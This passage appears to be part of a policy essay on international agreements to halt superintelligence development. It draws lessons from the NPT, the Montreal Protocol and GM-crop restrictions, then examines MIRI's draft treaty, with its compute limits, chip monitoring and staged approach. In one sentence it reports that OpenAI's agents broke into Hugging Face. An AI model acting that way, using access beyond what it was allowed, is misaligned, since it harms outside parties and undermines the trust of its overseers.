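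The field had little money in 1974, but that changed quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method that November, during the moratorium, and Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, opened in 1976. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing others to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the US government had not yet certified. The government began to relax the rules in 1979, mainly because the experiments seemed safer than people had feared. If it hadn't, the rules might have come under much more strain.

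The NPT required more of its members, but they gave up a weapon rather than a commercial product. A member can still build nuclear power stations if inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check how it uses the fuel. The treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, North Korea built them after leaving, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for years while it was a member. If a single superintelligence project anywhere could kill everyone, a treaty on superintelligence would need a better record.

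Europeans lost little by restricting GM crops. The EU approved almost no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban growing GM crops even if the EU considers them safe, and more than half have done so. Farmers could go on planting ordinary crops, shoppers saw no benefit in the new ones, and much of the profit would have gone to American seed companies. The EU gave up growing most GM crops but kept importing GM soya to feed its livestock. A country could treat AI the same way by training no advanced models at home and renting them from abroad, but this would do nothing to slow the countries that train them.

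### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and filled insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that 183 countries had ratified the protocol and that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

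Sunstein argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded far more than the Kyoto climate treaty mainly because it offered the United States a much better balance of costs and benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the American cost of the Montreal Protocol at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion. Even if no other country had joined, the benefit to Americans would have been about $1.4 trillion, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the most influential analyses of Kyoto suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if every country complied.

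Giving up CFCs cost little, partly because chemists could replace them fairly cheaply. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that the companies best placed to make the replacements were the ones that already made CFCs, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. DuPont, the largest producer, got only about 2% of its sales from CFCs.

This explains why the United States wanted the treaty. A country that gained less might have preferred to stay out, keep making CFCs and sell them to everyone else. To prevent this, the treaty banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members.

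The effect of such a ban grows with the number of members. Suppose staying out is worth 10 to a country, but it loses 0.2 for each member it can no longer trade with. With 30 members, an outsider loses 6 in trade and does better staying out. With 60, it loses 12 and does better joining, which increases the loss for those still outside. Once membership passes 50, every remaining country does better by joining.

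India followed roughly this path. It had planned to expand its production of CFCs, but Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that it signed the Montreal Protocol in 1992, as its potential market shrank and members promised to help pay for the phase-out. The money came from a fund that rich countries had set up to cover poorer countries' costs. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. Poorer countries also started with looser limits, though they eventually had to meet the same limits as everyone else.

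Countries outside the treaty took the threat of a trade ban seriously because members had good reason to impose one. If CFC production had moved to those countries, members would have lost the business and the ozone layer would still have been damaged. The threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out.

Threats have been much harder to design in other treaties. Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Kyoto's main penalty required a country that missed its target to make larger cuts in the next period. It was weak because the country could refuse to join the next agreement unless its new target was generous. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, comply, and cut emissions substantially, and that trying to fix one of these usually makes the others harder to achieve. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*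 counts Montreal among the few environmental treaties that have succeeded.

Even the Montreal Protocol has been violated. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite research that found a rise in emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 from China. Scientists traced the emissions by sampling the air, and the ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating by some factories. A secret AI project would leave no such trace in the air, and there might be no time to correct a violation.

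### Are the economic forces as strong as they look?

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint is common, even if the Montreal Protocol worked only because the chemistry happened to be favourable. She lists technologies with apparent economic value that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, GM food, human cloning and much medical research. For example, she writes that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people worldwide each year.

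Grace thinks the economic incentive to develop a technology is often weak, even where nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness in 1930 alone. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against them are "feebler than commonly thought".

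She also thinks restraint requires less coordination than people claim. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Similarly, convincing AI developers that a superintelligence would probably kill them too might achieve much of what a treaty would.

The obvious objection is that none of these technologies promised as much as AI does. Giving up a strep A vaccine was terrible for patients, but no company or country lost global standing as a result. Most of the other technologies had substitutes. Countries that turned away from nuclear power, for example, could burn coal and gas. The restraint was also often local, and local restraint would not stop a dangerous AI. France banned fracking in 2011, while the United States used it to become the world's largest gas producer.

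Genetic modification of humans supports Grace's argument better. As she points out, countries have mostly avoided it without an explicit agreement, although it might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. But the advantage would take a generation to arrive and nobody knows how large it would be, whereas a company can start selling a better AI model within weeks. AI also improves in small steps. Each new model may earn money without doing great harm, until one crosses a threshold that nobody could see beforehand, so the good information Grace describes may not arrive in time.

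Her list refutes the idea that somebody will always build whatever is profitable. It is weaker evidence against Mechanize's narrower claim, that humanity can't give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, because hardly anything on the list offered such advantages.

### Changing what restraint pays

An AI agreement would probably have to deliberately create some of the favourable conditions that the Montreal Protocol started with. One way is to halt only the development of more capable AI and let everyone keep using what already exists, which makes restraint worth more than it would be under a total ban. In the earlier repeated game, where racing alone brought 30, restraint worth 10 a round lasted only if countries gave the next round at least 77% as much weight as the current one. If keeping existing AI raised the value of restraint to 20, the minimum weight would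 fall to 38%.

Frontier AI companies would be much less happy than their customers with an agreement to stop releasing better models. DuPont could replace CFCs with something else it made, but Anthropic sells only AI, and its share price depends on years of fast growth. If nobody could release a better model, competitors would gradually catch up and push prices down. Investors would lose much of what they paid for, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against the agreement. Society would keep most of the benefit of existing AI, though existing AI can also do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

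Being first to develop AI would matter less if countries shared the benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes up a proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues for an international organisation that would halt AI development above a certain amount of computing power. Countries could still develop safe AI, and its benefits would go to the whole world.

In the RAND model of a race, sharing the payoffs could make a country easier to deter from accelerating. In the earlier example, the winner got 100 and the loser 40, so a country gained 12 by accelerating alone, and a danger that lowered its payoff by 5 was not enough to deter it. If the two countries agreed to share until the winner had 80 and the loser 60, accelerating alone would gain only 4, and the same danger would deter a country from doing so.

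The weakness is that the winner has to keep its promise after winning, when others may be unable to enforce it. A country also can't easily share military superiority without losing it. And sharing a technology can spread its dangers. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would reduce what a company gains by winning. The company would commit in advance to give up part of its profit if that profit ever reached an extreme level. Suppose a company promised half of any profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion a year. Amodei's hypothetical company with revenue of $3 trillion would owe nothing if a quarter of that were profit, because $750 billion is below the threshold. With a threshold that high, the clause would hardly affect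 a race between companies.

It might with a lower threshold, but then companies would have more reason to refuse the clause or get out of it later. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns long before anyone reached it. A windfall clause also wouldn't discourage a government that wanted AI for its army.

An agreement to sell advanced AI chips only to other members would come closest to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. A country that stayed out or was caught cheating couldn't buy the chips from members. This should work on the many countries that can't make such chips themselves. It would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and weaker still against the United States, whose companies design most of them. Chip makers would also lose customers if members carried out the threat, whereas Montreal's ban protected its members' industries from outside competition. Outsiders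 would pay smugglers more as AI became more valuable.

Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm they cause to others. Suppose releasing a model would earn $5 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it should hold the model back. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, its expected cost is $1 billion, and it still expects to profit from releasing the model.

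Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap, though insurers might not be able to cover damage on this scale. Because nobody could sue after an extinction, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the danger in advance. Governments that want an industry to grow may instead limit what companies must pay after an accident, as the US has done for the owners of nuclear power stations since 1957.

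### What MIRI's treaty would halt

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably lead to human extinction. Its draft treaty would let members keep today's AI and would control who can get chips. The United States and China would join first, and other countries could join later. The two founders would form a council in which each had a veto, and a technical body would run inspections.

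The central rules limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. The draft counts this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on a chip:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that already exists | Banned |
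| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban would start well below the frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was trained with about four times the compute limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says about 30 models had passed ten times the limit by 2025.

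A cap on computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing power. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about half a chip. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they normally oppose restrictions on research but see no alternative here.

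### What members would keep, and how others would check

Members could keep using existing models and could develop AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation. They could get permission to exceed the training limits for uses like self-driving cars. They could also go on making AI chips, although the council could limit how many.

Inspectors would mostly watch the chips, because software is easy to hide. Within 120 days, each member would have to house every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, at a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Any chips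 they couldn't check would have to stay switched off.

Small sites would be the hardest to find. According to the annotated draft, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. It is unclear whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 chips, and one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. The draft therefore also relies on spying, whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

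These checks assume that existing models can do little towards building superintelligence. That assumption was more reasonable in August 2025 than it was a year later, when Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own measure. An agreement today would therefore have to monitor what existing models are used for, which is much harder than telling whether somebody is training a new one. The draft warns that such monitoring could be difficult or even impossible if the models became capable enough.

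Countries that stayed out would normally get no AI chips from members, though they could rent monitored ones remotely unless members forbade that too. Members could buy chip-making machines only if both the United States and China agreed, because a member might build chip factories and then leave the agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to join as a state. It could accept inspections under a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

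A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that time, the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. If a country tried to build it anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force. That last threat might deter a small country, but Barrett's warning about severe punishments applies to countries with nuclear weapons, including both founding members.

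### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would have substantial downsides. Members would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments would gain powers they could abuse, though Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says an ideal treaty would require very little sacrifice, and concedes that this one would not fully meet that standard.

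The halt might also last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might want to see years of success in making AI do what people intend, and wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. People would give up much more under a long halt than under the one-year delays discussed earlier, especially those who would die before it ended.

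Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would have no fund for countries that lose by joining. Instead, they would get access to chips and protection from a dangerous race. Compensating them fully for the gains they gave up would be very expensive. Even the modest yearly gain that Acemoglu expects from AI, applied worldwide, is more than 300 times the total rich countries had paid into Montreal's fund by July 2007. Compensation would be smaller if existing AI could deliver much of that gain, because members would give up only the rest.

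Whether restraint is worth the sacrifice depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments. Jones's model supports this view if people are fairly averse to risk and AI would not also lengthen their lives. A government that assumed much lower risk aversion might refuse to sign an agreement.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI therefore suggests approaching it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start keeping track of their own chips. Next, they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them. The incident channel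 the two governments agreed on in September resembles part of the second stage. Neither government would lose much money before the third stage, so progress through the first two would be weak evidence that they were willing to pay for restraint.
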